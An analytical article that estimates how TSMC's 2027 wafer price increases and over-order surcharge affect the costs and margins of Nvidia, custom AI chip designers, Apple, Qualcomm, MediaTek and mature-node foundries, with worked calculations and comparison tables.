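Nvidia could pass on only the extra cost by raising its prices by less than 1%. To keep its gross margin at 74.8%, it would have to raise prices by about 3% and collect $13 billion to $15 billion more a year, roughly four times the extra cost from TSMC. 许 writes that more expensive packaging would either reduce Nvidia's margin or force its customers to pay more. A 20% CoWoS increase alone, however, would take only about 0.6 percentage points off the margin on a B200.

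Nvidia's executives have given little sign that TSMC's prices worry them. Taiwanese media reported in June 2024 that Huang thought TSMC charged too little and would support an increase. That November, the Morgan Stanley note relayed by TrendForce said Nvidia had agreed to higher prices for 2025. Both reports predate the 2027 plan, and Huang had good reason to be friendly to a supplier whose capacity he needed. But Nvidia's gross margin in its latest quarter was almost the same as the 74.6% it reported for the quarter to October 2024, so the increases since then seem to have done it little lasting harm.

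The shortage also lets Nvidia charge more, whatever TSMC does. Chief financial officer Colette Kress said on 1 December 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Nvidia's price depends mainly on what its customers will pay, and Morgan Stanley estimates a rise of $20,000 per accelerator from Blackwell to Rubin. Higher TSMC prices would explain perhaps 1% or 2% of that increase.

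Memory costs have risen enough that Nvidia has to respond. Zafar reports that Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass the increase on to its customers. Nvidia may also halve the memory attached to each server processor in its Rubin racks, according to TrendForce. It can't make a similar cut to the processor dies in a finished design. Selling more dies with some of their circuits switched off could save a few hundred dollars at most, which is hardly worth a weaker product.

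Nvidia will probably absorb the TSMC increase at first and recover it, along with much larger costs, when it next prices a new product. Epoch assumes that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its wafer is finished. Wafers bought at January's prices would therefore start to affect Nvidia's costs around mid-March 2027, or later if Nvidia sells older stock first.

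## Custom AI chips and orders above the agreed volume

A 10% increase in wafer prices would add about $130 to the cost of an Nvidia accelerator, and roughly the same to a custom AI chip of the same size. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own chips partly to avoid Nvidia's margin, so wafers make up a larger share of what they pay for each chip. Many of their orders also go through companies much smaller than Nvidia. These companies may find it harder to pay TSMC's surcharge on wafers above the agreed volume, or the cash it reportedly wants in advance.

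### How companies buy custom chips

A cloud company such as Google decides what its chip should do and often writes much of the code that describes the circuits. It then hires a design-service firm, such as Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, GUC or Alchip. The firm lays out the transistors and supplies the blocks that connect the chip to its memory and other chips. It sends the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out, then orders the wafers, arranges packaging and testing, and sells the working chips to the cloud company. The cloud company pays an engineering fee for the design and then a price per chip, which includes the firm's margin.

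Some buyers do more of the chip design themselves. Amazon, for example, owns a chip design company, Annapurna Labs. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon has been taping out more AI chips and that Annapurna has gained 3nm capacity as a result. Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced nodes and packaging.

TechSpot reports that investors expect Google's Axion, Microsoft's Cobalt 200 and Horizon, and Tesla's AI5 to add to GUC's revenue in 2027. TSMC's *2026Q2 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) show that TSMC owned 35% of GUC at the end of June, a stake worth NT$226 billion (about $7 billion), nearly four times its value a year earlier. If GUC absorbed $10 million of TSMC's price increase, TSMC would gain $10 million as the supplier and lose about $3.5 million, before tax, as a shareholder.

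### Who pays when wafers cost more

Cloud companies and design firms keep their contracts private, but they have only a few ways to deal with a rise in wafer prices. The table applies each to a chip with the same parts as Nvidia's B200, which costs about $6,500 to make. It assumes that the design firm earns a gross margin of 25%, which is in line with what GUC and Alchip have reported in recent years but lower than what Broadcom and Marvell earn.

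| Arrangement | Who pays TSMC | Added to the buyer's cost by a 10% rise | Added by a 25% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per chip | Design firm | Nothing until the next price talks | Nothing until the next price talks |
| Cost plus a fixed fee | Design firm | $130 | $326 |
| Cost plus a percentage | Design firm | $173 | $434 |
| Buyer orders the wafers itself | Buyer | $130 | $326 |

Taiwanese chip designers seem to have many fixed-price contracts. TechSpot reports that their gross margins could fall by 4 to 5 percentage points if they can't pass on the 2027 increases, a risk they wouldn't face if their prices rose automatically with TSMC's. The estimate covers all kinds of designers, not only those that make custom AI chips.

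It also gives a rough idea of how much these companies spend at foundries. If a designer keeps its own prices the same, its margin falls by the foundry price increase multiplied by the share of sales it spends at foundries. A 10% increase that lowers margin by 4 to 5 points therefore implies that the designer spends 40% to 50% of its sales at foundries. For a 20% increase, the same loss implies 20% to 25%. Nvidia spends only 7% to 8% of its sales at TSMC.

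No public source gives both the cost and the price of a named custom chip. The closest is a forecast that a new Alchip project for an unnamed US customer will bring in about $1 billion in 2027, starting in the second quarter. If 20% to 50% of that goes to TSMC, a 10% price increase would cost Alchip $20 million to $50 million. At a 25% gross margin, the project would earn $250 million before the increase, so absorbing it would cost Alchip 8% to 20% of the project's gross profit, while Nvidia would lose about 1% of its own.

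Alchip therefore has a much stronger reason than Nvidia to pass the increase on. Its customers may have to accept the higher price, because moving a finished design to another firm or foundry takes too long to help in 2027. TechSpot reports that some Taiwanese chip designers are also prepared to drop cheap products and use the wafers for advanced custom chips. This suggests that they expect custom-chip buyers to pay the increase.

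### Comparison with a bought accelerator

The next table compares three chips with the same parts and manufacturing cost, assuming the supplier passes on only its extra cost.

| Chip | Price | Wafers up 10% ($130) | Wafers up 25% ($326) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom chip, supplier's gross margin 25% | $8,667 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Custom chip, supplier's gross margin 50% | $13,000 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Nvidia B200 | $35,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

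As a share of the chip's price, the same $130 is four times as large for the cheapest custom chip as for the B200. If the cloud company buys the memory itself, the design firm can't add a margin to it, so the firm's price drops to about $3,900 and the $130 is 3.4% of that. It is 1.7% of the cloud company's total spending on the chip, including memory.

Although the increase is a larger percentage of the custom chip's price, its buyer pays the same extra $130 as Nvidia's customer and still saves more than $20,000 per chip, before design costs and any difference in performance. If every supplier instead raised its price enough to keep its percentage margin, all three prices would rise by 2%. The cheapest custom chip would go up by $173 and the B200 by $700, widening the price gap.

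The cost of designing the chip matters more than the increase in wafer prices. If the design costs $500 million and the cloud company buys 500,000 chips, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each, nearly eight times the effect of a 10% increase in wafer prices. For a company deciding whether to develop a custom chip, the number it will use therefore matters much more than TSMC's 2027 prices.

### What the surcharge adds

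Buyers who underestimate that number may have to pay the 10% to 15% surcharge that Nikkei reported on extra wafers. For a customer that orders extra wafers, the average increase is:

**average increase = base increase + surcharge × extra wafers ÷ all wafers**

Suppose that a customer agrees to buy 100 wafers and then orders 30 more. At the highest reported rates, it pays 10% more for the first 100 and 25% more for the other 30:

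**10% + 15% × 30 ÷ 130 = 13.5%**

If a wafer costs $20,000 in 2026, the 100 agreed wafers cost $2.2 million in 2027 and the 30 extra ones cost $750,000, for a total of $2.95 million. A customer that had agreed to all 130 from the start would pay $2.86 million. The low forecast therefore adds $90,000 to the customer's bill, or $3,000 for each extra wafer.

| Extra wafers on an agreed 100 | Average increase at the lowest rates (5% and 15%) | Average increase at the highest rates (10% and 25%) |
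|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| 30 | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 17.5% |

Even a customer that doubles its order pays an average of only 17.5% more per wafer, not the 25% in the headlines. The 25% applies only to wafers above the agreed volume, so it matters when a company is deciding whether to buy more. It probably wouldn't stop many cloud companies from doing so. On the cheapest custom chip in the comparison, it adds $326 to a price of $8,667, and the alternative may be to buy from Nvidia at several times the price.

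New custom chips are especially likely to need extra wafers, because there are no past sales to base a forecast on. Unlike Nvidia, a design firm with a single large project also can't meet unexpected demand by moving wafers from another product on the same node.

A firm with several customers might be able to offset one customer's extra orders against another's shortfall. That depends on whether TSMC measures the agreed volume by company, node or individual chip, which is unclear from the reports. If TSMC measures it by company, a cloud company would have a small reason to order through Broadcom rather than through a smaller firm, because Broadcom's volume covers many customers.

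### Early commitment and over-ordering

The surcharge rewards customers that commit early, but committing to too many wafers is also expensive. Consider a chip designer that is deciding whether to add one more wafer to its agreed volume. If it later needs the wafer, it saves the $3,000 surcharge. If it doesn't, and has to pay anyway, it loses $22,000. With *P* as the probability that it will need the wafer, the commitment is worthwhile when:

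**3,000 × P > 22,000 × (1 − P), or P > 88%**

If TSMC let the designer postpone an unneeded wafer for $2,000, the threshold would fall to 40%. How much the surcharge encourages over-ordering therefore depends on how strictly TSMC enforces the agreed volume, and those terms are private.

The shortage gives customers a stronger reason to over-order, because TSMC may have no extra wafers to sell at any price. One wafer yields about 15 accelerators the size of a B200. If each is worth $5,000 more to a cloud company than it costs, the company loses $75,000 by going without the wafer. It then makes sense to commit to a wafer that the company has only a 23% chance of needing.

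TSMC guards against this with the data-centre checks that Wei described in July. 张 reports that Wei told analysts TSMC also considers the cloud companies' capital spending and finances, and whether they can get other components. Those components matter because a data centre can't use accelerators without memory.

According to 张, TSMC generally doesn't let customers sublet or auction their capacity, though a few may cooperate by licensing masks. A customer that orders too much therefore can't count on selling its surplus to a rival.

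These checks have limits because an inspector can see whether a building has racks and power, but not whether anyone will pay to use the computers in two years. Wei said in July that TSMC's judgment of demand "might not be correct", according to TSMC's transcript of the call.

### Credit limits and cash in advance

In November 2026, TSMC was also reported to be checking whether its customers could pay. The earliest dated account is Eastmoney's brief of 16 November, *AI循环融资疑虑升温 台积电拟根据各公司信用额度供应产能* (2026), which cites Commercial Times. The newspaper's unnamed insiders said that TSMC sets a credit limit for each customer, based on the customer's balance sheet, and wants cash for any part of an order above the limit. Some customers also have to pay in advance to reserve capacity. TSMC was reportedly worried about circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's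 purchases.

The sourcing is weak. TechSpot and Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged*, both credit the story to the Chinese site Kuai Keji, but Eastmoney's brief predates the reports that Faisal dates to 18–20 November. The articles therefore probably all come from the same insiders. Faisal notes that TSMC has neither confirmed the reports nor announced a new policy.

TSMC's accounts, which its board approved in August, contain a passage very similar to the November story. TSMC estimates how much customers will fail to pay from past losses and each customer's finances, competitiveness and business outlook. Commercial Times' insiders gave almost the same list. But in the accounts, TSMC uses these factors to decide how much money to set aside for bad debts, not how many wafers a customer can order. TSMC may use the same ratings for both purposes, or someone may have mistaken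 an accounting rule for a new sales policy.

TSMC's accounts show why it might want credit limits. It normally gives customers about 30 days to pay. At the end of June, they owed it NT$436 billion (about $14 billion), 56% more than six months earlier, while quarterly revenue had grown by only 19%. Almost none of this debt was more than a month overdue, so if TSMC has tightened its terms, it is preparing for future defaults.

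There is better evidence for advance payments, which began before November. 张 puts them at NT$234 billion, about $7 billion, at the end of June. TSMC's cash flow statement shows that a category that would include long-term customer deposits brought in NT$102.5 billion in the first half of 2026. This is consistent with a large increase in advance payments, but it doesn't confirm 张's figure because the category also covers other liabilities.

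Paying early effectively raises the price of wafers. A design firm that pays six months before delivery, rather than one month after, has to finance the wafers for seven more months. At 6% annual interest, this adds 3.5% to the cost of each wafer, more than the smallest price increase that DigiTimes reported for 2027. A 10% price increase would also mean that the firm's credit limit covers 9% fewer wafers.

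Custom-chip firms are short of cash even on normal terms. They pay for wafers soon after the fab finishes them, but their customers pay only when the packaged chips arrive. If packaging and delivery take ten weeks and both sides allow 30 days for payment, the firm has to finance ten weeks of wafers. For a firm spending $300 million at TSMC over nine months on a project, that is about $77 million. 张 reports that MediaTek, GUC and Alchip are raising money through convertible bonds, share sales abroad and bank loans. A cloud company could also pay for some of the wafers itself.

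People in the supply chain told 张 that large AI projects would probably get advanced wafers first and that small ones would find it much harder to get them. Neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI computing, have net debt of about 7.5 times their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, compared with 0.1 times for six large technology companies. Wei denied in April that TSMC favours particular customers when capacity is tight (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman C.C. Wei denies customer favoritism regarding tight 1Q26 capacity*). But a credit limit based on balance sheets would favour the largest companies even if TSMC applied the same rule to everyone.

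## Phone processors

A 10% rise in wafer prices would add only about $6 to the cost of Apple's A20 Pro, the processor in the iPhone 18 Pro. The phone starts at $1,199, so that is about 0.5% of the retail price, close to the 0.4% for an Nvidia B200. Apple's move from 3nm to 2nm probably adds at least twice as much per chip as the 2027 increase will, and memory has cost Apple far more than either.

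### Small dies in a shrinking market

The A20 Pro, launched in September 2026, is the first 2nm chip in an iPhone, according to TrendForce's *Inside iPhone 18 Pro and Duo* (2026). Qualcomm and MediaTek, which sell processors to makers of Android phones, will probably use a refined version of 2nm called N2P for their next flagship chips.

A phone processor has a small die and needs neither CoWoS packaging nor high-bandwidth memory, so an increase in wafer prices adds only a few dollars to the cost of each chip. An increase of $6 per chip would still cost a company that sold 100 million phones an extra $600 million. Apple could afford that, since it would be about 0.1% of its $479 billion revenue for fiscal 2026.

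It is hard to add $6 to the price of a phone, though, because phones sell at round prices that usually stay the same for about a year. Apple's latest increase on its Pro models was $100. Demand is also weak. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) forecasts the steepest annual fall in shipments the industry has ever had, with the average price of a phone rising by 27.6% to $581. Someone with a working phone can keep it for another year, whereas a cloud company expects to earn money from an accelerator and may have waited months for it.

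### The cost of a 2nm phone chip

The A19 Pro, the A20 Pro's 3nm predecessor, has an area of 98.6 square millimetres, according to Notebookcheck. About 640 dies of 100 square millimetres fit on a wafer. TSMC doesn't publish its yields, so suppose that 90% of the dies work on 3nm and 80% on the newer 2nm. With the rumored wafer prices of $20,000 and $30,000, a working die costs:

**3nm: $20,000 ÷ (640 × 0.9) = $35**

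**2nm: $30,000 ÷ (640 × 0.8) = $59**

The move to 2nm therefore adds $24 per chip, $17 from the more expensive wafer and $7 from the lower yield. The $7 should shrink as TSMC gets better at making 2nm chips. A 10% price increase in 2027 would then add $5.90.

The table repeats the calculation for the lower 2nm prices that circulated in late 2025. The last column combines the move from 3nm with a 2027 price increase of 5% to 10%.

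| 2nm wafer price | Cost of a working die | Added by the move from 3nm | Added by 5% in 2027 | Added by 10% in 2027 | Move and increase together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | $42.97 | $8.25 | $2.15 | $4.30 | $10–13 |
| $24,000 | $46.88 | $12.15 | $2.34 | $4.69 | $14–17 |
| $30,000 | $58.59 | $23.87 | $2.93 | $5.86 | $27–30 |

If DigiTimes' range of 3% to 6% is right, the 2027 increase would add $1.80 to $3.50 per die even at the highest wafer price. Notebookcheck's *Newly leaked A20 Pro die shot suggests major GPU boost* describes a bigger graphics section and a reworked memory connection, which could make the A20 Pro's die larger than 100 square millimetres. At 120 square millimetres, with the same yield, the die would cost $71 and a 10% increase would add $7.10.

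Sohail notes that the Nikkei report doesn't mention whether the increase covers 2nm. DigiTimes later put 2nm at the upper end of its range of price increases, so Apple will probably pay more.

### The $10 to $20 estimate

In July, TrendForce cited an estimate by the Chinese technology site MyDrivers that Apple's foundry cost per processor could rise by $10 to $20. The estimate includes both the higher cost of the 2nm process and TSMC's price increases. It is consistent with the example if a 2nm wafer costs $22,000 to $24,000, but too low if the wafer costs $30,000.

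The estimate is much too high for the 2027 increase alone. For a 10% rise to add $10, a working die would have to cost $100. Even at $30,000 a wafer, that would mean only 47% of the dies work. A $20 increase would require a yield of 23%. In the table, the 2027 increase is between a tenth and a third of the combined cost.

Published estimates of the whole chip's cost differ more than threefold. Wccftech reports that the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News expected the price to rise 70%, from $50 to $85. Wccftech finds these prices suspiciously low, because earlier estimates put the A17 Pro at $130. But the 70% rise is close to the 69% in the example at $30,000 a wafer, and packaging and testing could account for the difference in dollars. The $130 estimate is harder to explain, because at $20,000 a wafer it would mean that only about a quarter of the A17 Pro's dies worked.

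The highest estimate, $280, is even less plausible as Apple's cost, because it implies a 2nm yield of 17%. Saleem's *Apple's A20 Chip To See An 80 Percent Cost Hike* also attributes this estimate to a Taiwanese newspaper. MacRumors' *Apple's A20 Chip Could Be Massively More Expensive* (2025) describes $280 as the unit price that suppliers expect for flagship 2nm phone chips in general. That would make more sense for a Qualcomm processor, whose price also covers Qualcomm's design work and profit.

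### Whether the A20 Pro counts as HPC

MyDrivers also suggested that the A20 Pro might count as high-performance computing (HPC), in which case Apple could have to pay the 10% to 15% surcharge on extra HPC orders. This is unlikely because TSMC reports smartphones as a separate category, and its HPC category starts with notebook processors. Apple's description of the A20 Pro as "desktop-class" is a marketing term.

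TSMC could define HPC differently when it sets prices, but the plan DigiTimes described for 2026 also treated phone processors separately, with a smaller increase than for HPC chips.

Even if the surcharge did apply, it would cost Apple little. Suppose Apple ordered 10% more A20 Pro wafers than it had agreed to, at the highest reported rates. Each chip from the extra wafers would cost $8.80 more than one from the agreed wafers, but the average cost per chip would rise by only 80 cents.

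The surcharge is a more realistic risk for the M6, Apple's 2nm chip for Macs, which probably does count as HPC. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) reports that Apple sold more Macs in fiscal 2026 than in any earlier year and still couldn't meet demand. Apple may therefore want more M6 wafers than it agreed to buy.

### What the three companies have done about prices

Apple raised the starting prices of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max by $100 in September. It had already raised the prices of 14 other products, including every Mac and iPad, and blamed the memory shortage, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Max Component Costs Could Rise Nearly $300* (2026).

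These increases haven't fully protected Apple's profits. Apple (2026) reported a gross margin of 47.9% for the quarter to 26 September, about one percentage point of which came from tariff refunds. It forecast 45% to 46% for the next quarter, a fall that Snell attributes entirely to memory. Snell mentions TSMC only positively in his account of the November earnings call, saying that pressure on the older processes has eased and supply is improving now that Apple's newest chips use 2nm.

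Qualcomm has linked its prices to foundry costs more directly. In July, Qualcomm (2026) said costs were rising across the industry, listing wafer fabrication first and memory fifth, and that it was taking "concrete actions" to reflect this in its prices. The new prices were due to start on 1 September, according to *Qualcomm's profit slid as higher costs squeezed margins* (Tolomia, 2026). *QCOM (Trans)* (Dolphin Research, 2026), which contains notes on the earnings call, describes the increases as double-digit.

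Qualcomm said these costs had already affected its results for the quarter to June 2026, so TSMC's January 2027 increase can't be the cause. This fits Culpium's report that some TSMC customers had begun to pay more during 2026, though Qualcomm also buys from other foundries.

MediaTek said in February that it would adjust its prices because AI was straining the supply chain, according to The Business Standard's *Taiwan's MediaTek flags supply chain crunch from AI, says will adjust prices*. Liu and Chen report in *MediaTek and Qualcomm face 2nm, memory cost pressures* that MediaTek and Qualcomm planned to charge more for their 2026 flagship processors because of both foundry and memory costs.

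### Margins and bargaining power

The three companies' gross margins are hard to compare, because Apple's includes services such as iCloud and Qualcomm's includes patent licences. Apple's gross margin on products alone was 37.5% in the June quarter, excluding tariff refunds, according to Earnings Call Intelligence (2026). Qualcomm's overall gross margin has been around 55% in recent years. Its chip business had a pre-tax margin of 26% in the June quarter, compared with 69% for licensing.

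MediaTek has less room than Apple to absorb a price increase. It forecast a gross margin of 46% and operating expenses of 31% of revenue for the last quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's *MediaTek (2454) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. That leaves an operating margin of 15%. If wafers make up half of MediaTek's manufacturing costs, absorbing a 10% increase would cut its operating margin by 2.7 points, nearly a fifth of its operating profit. Absorbing $5.90 on a $1,199 phone would cut Apple's margin on that phone by about half a point.

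Apple also has more ways to recover the added cost. It can charge more for storage or sell more services, while Qualcomm and MediaTek have to recover it from phone makers whose own sales are falling. But Qualcomm and MediaTek are each other's main rivals in expensive Android phones and face the same increase, so a phone maker can't avoid it by switching between them.

None of the three is in a strong position at TSMC. Counterpoint Research's *Chipflation* (2026) argues that Apple has lost much of its power over chip suppliers and that Nvidia now has it. Qualcomm's phone business is losing Apple as a customer because Apple has begun to use its own modems. MediaTek may become more important to TSMC as it makes more custom AI chips. Analysts expect these chips to bring in NT$535 billion in 2027, according to S&P Global (2026), close to MediaTek's total 2025 revenue of NT$596 billion. That might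 help MediaTek get wafers, but it also gives the company a reason to use them for AI chips instead of phone chips.

### How much of a phone's price the increase explains

The parts in an iPhone 17 Pro cost about $582, according to TechInsights estimates reported by Gotechtor. TrendForce's *iPhone 18 Pro BOM Cost Expected to Surge Nearly 40%* (2026) forecasts a 38% increase for the 256 GB iPhone 18 Pro. On $582, that is about $220, within Counterpoint's range of $200 to $250. TechInsights expected memory and storage alone to add $144.

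Based on the example, moving to 2nm accounts for $8 to $24 of the $220, or 4% to 11%. *iPhone 17 Pro Max vs iPhone 18 Pro Max* (Bai, 2026) also ranks the new processor and its packaging as the second-largest cause after memory, though for the more expensive model. The 2027 wafer increase accounts for none of the $220, because Apple built the first iPhone 18 Pros with chips made at 2026 prices.

Memory and wafers should both become more expensive in early 2027. TrendForce expects memory to rise from about 34% of the phone's parts cost in the third quarter of 2026 to more than 40% in the first half of 2027. If the other parts still cost about $530, memory would go from $273 to at least $353. That adds $80, while a 10% increase in wafer prices would add $5.90 to the cost of the processor, or 7% of the combined increase. The phone's modem and other chips also come from foundries, and if they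 contain another $40 worth of wafers, the same 10% increase would add $4 more.

To recover the $5.90 and keep its 37.5% margin on products, Apple would have to charge about $9 more. Counterpoint calculated that Apple needed to raise prices by $250 to $350 to protect its margin on the iPhone 18 range, but Apple raised the price of the Pro models by $100. Since Apple is absorbing so much of its memory costs, it is unlikely to change its prices because of another $9. If it raises the price of its next Pro model by another $100 in autumn 2027, the higher price of the processor's wafers might account for 6% to 9% of the increase.

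Android buyers may pay more, because TrendForce expects phone makers with thinner margins to pass on a larger part of their costs. These phone makers also have to pay what Qualcomm charges. If a flagship Qualcomm processor sells for about $280, a 10% rise in its price would add about $28 to the cost of a phone. A 10% rise in wafer prices would add only about $7 to Qualcomm's cost for a die of 120 square millimetres.

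## Chips made on mature nodes

A 10% rise in wafer prices would add only a few cents to the cost of most chips made on mature nodes, but many of these chips sell for about a dollar. Wafers can make up 40% of a cheap chip's price, compared with about 4% for an Nvidia B200. The reasons for an increase are less clear than on advanced nodes. Wei said in July that demand for most mature processes was weak.

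### What the older processes make

TSMC's 12nm process is a refinement of its 16nm one. Chip designers use both for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips, television processors and the chips that interpret a car's radar signals. They use 28nm for many of the same products, and for the display drivers that control a phone screen's pixels and the microcontrollers that run parts of a car. Image sensors and simpler display drivers are often made on even older processes. Many power-management chips, which convert a power supply's voltage into the voltages that other chips need, use 0.18 micron (180nm), a process from the late 1990s.

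A newer node shrinks digital circuits, so more chips fit on a wafer. Power chips shrink much less, because their largest transistors have to carry high currents and withstand voltages that would destroy a small one. Most power-management chips are made with a type of process called BCD, which combines three kinds of transistor on one die: bipolar for precise analogue signals, CMOS for digital logic and DMOS for switching large currents.

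Foundries make most 0.18 micron chips on 8-inch wafers and most chips at 90nm and below on 12-inch wafers. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so it holds about 13,800 chips of 5 square millimetres instead of about 6,100. Processing it costs less than 2.25 times as much, so chips from a 12-inch line are usually cheaper once the foundry has paid for the line. Foundries keep their 8-inch lines because they paid for the machines long ago and customers don't want to redesign a chip that works. They seldom build new 8-inch lines, so capacity grows slowly when demand picks up.

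### The shortage of power-management chips

On the July earnings call, Wei linked the shortages of power-management chips and sensors to AI, according to TSMC's transcript. He said AI data centres need many power-management chips, which are made on nodes such as 0.18 micron and 90nm. The sensors collect information about the environment for the data centres to analyse.

TrendForce's figures support him on power chips. The ten largest foundries used about 80% of their 8-inch capacity in 2025 and 88% in 2026, with 90% forecast for the second half of that year. TrendForce also estimated that the world's 8-inch capacity would fall by 2.4% in 2026, because cuts at TSMC and Samsung would exceed small additions at SMIC and Vanguard.

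Lost capacity explains roughly two points of the eight-point rise in utilisation, and higher demand explains the other six. If foundries had made the same number of wafers with 2.4% less capacity, utilisation would have risen only from 80% to 82%.

The shortage also affects chips that have nothing to do with AI. Smaller foundries have been moving capacity from image sensors and display drivers to power chips, which earn them more. A company that designs display drivers can therefore face a price increase even though phone and television sales are weak.

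Samsung's 8-inch lines run at about 70% of capacity, according to 凤凰网科技's *三星8英寸代工定下退场日* (2026), while its Korean rivals DB HiTek and SK keyfoundry have almost no spare capacity. Few designers would start a new chip on Samsung's lines, though, because the company plans to close them, and Samsung's processes may not suit the power chips in shortest supply.

### Why 12nm, 16nm and 28nm might cost more

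Wei's answer doesn't explain the increase of up to 10% that Nikkei reported for 12nm, 16nm and 28nm. AI hardware uses some chips made on these nodes, but they require few wafers. TrendForce mentions programmable chips at 28nm, and SK hynix's newest high-bandwidth memory has a 12nm TSMC die at the bottom of each stack. If this base die measures 130 square millimetres, one wafer supplies about 485 of them, enough for 60 Nvidia Rubin accelerators with eight memory stacks each. Ten million Rubins would need about 165,000 wafers, less than 2% of the mature wafers TSMC ships in a year. That might tighten supply at 12nm but wouldn't affect 28nm.

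Higher costs explain price increases better at smaller foundries than at TSMC. 张 reports that Vanguard, a Taiwanese foundry that specialises in mature nodes, wrote to customers on 13 March 2026 that equipment, materials, energy, precious metals, labour and transport had become more expensive. UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, expected a gross margin of around 35% in the third quarter, so about $65 of every $100 in sales goes on manufacturing. If half of this pays for materials, power, labour and transport, and they all become 10% more expensive, UMC would have to charge 3% more to recover the extra cost, or 5% more to keep its margin. On the same assumptions, and at its company-wide margin, TSMC could recover the cost by charging 1.7% more.

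TSMC might also be making mature wafers scarcer by closing or converting lines. TechNode reports that Liu Pei-chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research told Taiwanese media that the shortage of advanced wafers had led TSMC to reallocate capacity, which tightened supply on mature nodes. The old machines can't make 3nm chips, but TSMC can reuse the buildings and staff for work such as advanced packaging.

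In *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026), TrendForce expected TSMC to reduce its 12-inch mature capacity gradually over one to three years. TSMC was moving carefully because buyers of its advanced chips also need mature ones, such as controllers for managing servers remotely. TrendForce's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Cut 8-Inch Wafer Output, Boosting Korea’s DB HiTek* (2025) cited a Korean newspaper report that TSMC would cut its 8-inch lines by about 30% over the long term.

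In July, Wei said that TSMC continued to "increase, not decrease" its mature capacity, referring to what he called the higher value-added segment. His examples were a fab in Japan that makes image sensors and one in Germany for car and industrial chips. TSMC also planned to spend about 10% of its 2026 capital budget, or roughly $6 billion, on specialty processes. Wei's statement and TrendForce's forecast may both be right, because TSMC can add capacity for these products while cutting its total mature capacity.

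The cuts to 12-inch lines come too late to cause a general shortage by January 2027. In May 2026, TrendForce said 12-inch mature nodes were "not yet in severe shortage" and that TSMC's cuts would have a bigger effect after the second half of 2027, because a new chip takes nearly a year to go from finished design to mass production. Customers who know that capacity is shrinking may still accept a higher price to keep their share of it.

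TSMC's customers have few alternatives at 12nm and 16nm. Outside China, the main ones are Samsung and GlobalFoundries. UMC is developing a 12nm process with Intel, but volume production won't begin until 2028, according to StatementDog's *聯華電子 (UMC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). At 28nm, customers can choose from many more foundries, including UMC and several Chinese ones. TSMC might raise its 28nm price anyway because it doesn't mind losing its least profitable customers, which would make it easier to close old lines.

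All this makes a small increase on mature nodes more plausible than a full 10%. Morgan Stanley's head of Taiwan research expects TSMC to raise mature-node prices by at most 3% in 2027, according to IT之家's *野村证券：台积电正与客户展开2027年第二次涨价协商，预计自明年中生效* (2026). He still expects increases of 5% to 10% on advanced nodes, so his lower forecast is specific to the mature market. At the third-quarter 2026 rate, mature nodes bring TSMC about $33 billion a year, so an average increase of 3% would be worth about $1 billion and 10% would be worth $3.3 billion.

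### Whether other foundries hold TSMC back

TSMC was late to raise its mature-node prices. According to Chen (2026), in *AI demand lifts UMC, VIS, PSMC revenue*, foundries competed hard on price from 2023 to 2025, but Chinese price cutting eased and Taiwanese foundries have been raising their quotes since the start of 2026. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, gave a similar account in March and attributed the increases to cuts in 8-inch capacity and demand for AI power chips.

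The Chinese foundry SMIC had already raised the price of its 8-inch power-chip process by about 10% in late 2025, TrendForce reports. Korea's DB HiTek raised its prices in the first half of 2026 and planned to raise them again in the second, according to Edaily. Vanguard expects mature processes to stay in short supply through 2027 (Chen, 2026, *Vanguard International Semiconductor sees AI demand lift mature-node prices through 2027*).

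UMC's plans are the most useful comparison with TSMC's because they come from a named executive. Chief executive Jason Wang expects UMC's average selling price to be about 10% higher in 2027 than in 2026 (Chen, 2026, *UMC targets 10% ASP growth in 2027*). If UMC also sells a larger share of expensive products, its prices for individual wafers would rise by less than that on average. The 10% also includes the effect of any increases in late 2026, since the comparison is between full years.

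UMC expected only about $300 million of AI-related revenue in 2026, roughly 4% of its sales. It expected its shipments of 22nm, 28nm and 8-inch wafers to grow even though it also expected phone and computer sales to fall. Some of that growth could come from customers moving orders away from TSMC. Customers may also be buying early to avoid higher prices, in which case some of the demand will disappear once the new prices take effect.

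| Foundry | Reported price changes | Reported use of capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMC | Average selling price up about 10% in 2027 | Above 90% in the third quarter of 2026 | Chen; 张 |
| PSMC | Rumoured increase of 40% | Orders improving | 张 |
| Vanguard | Told customers of increases in March 2026 | Expects a shortage through 2027 | 张; Chen |
| SMIC | 8-inch power process up about 10% in late 2025 | No figure | TrendForce |
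| Hua Hong | No figure for 2027 | High, with some 8-inch lines fully booked | TechSpot |
| Nexchip | Customers have accepted higher prices for the first half of 2027 | High | TechSpot |
| DB HiTek | Raised in the first half of 2026, with more planned | Nearly full | Edaily; 凤凰网科技 |
| Samsung | Leaving 8-inch work by the end of 2030 | About 70% of 8-inch capacity | 凤凰网科技 |

These foundries would limit TSMC's price increases only if they had spare wafers to sell at the old price, and few do. Their own increases also give TSMC room to charge more. Suppose TSMC sells a 28nm wafer for $3,000 and a rival sells a similar one for $2,500. If the rival raises its price by 10%, to $2,750, TSMC can raise its own by 8%, to $3,240, without widening the $500 gap.

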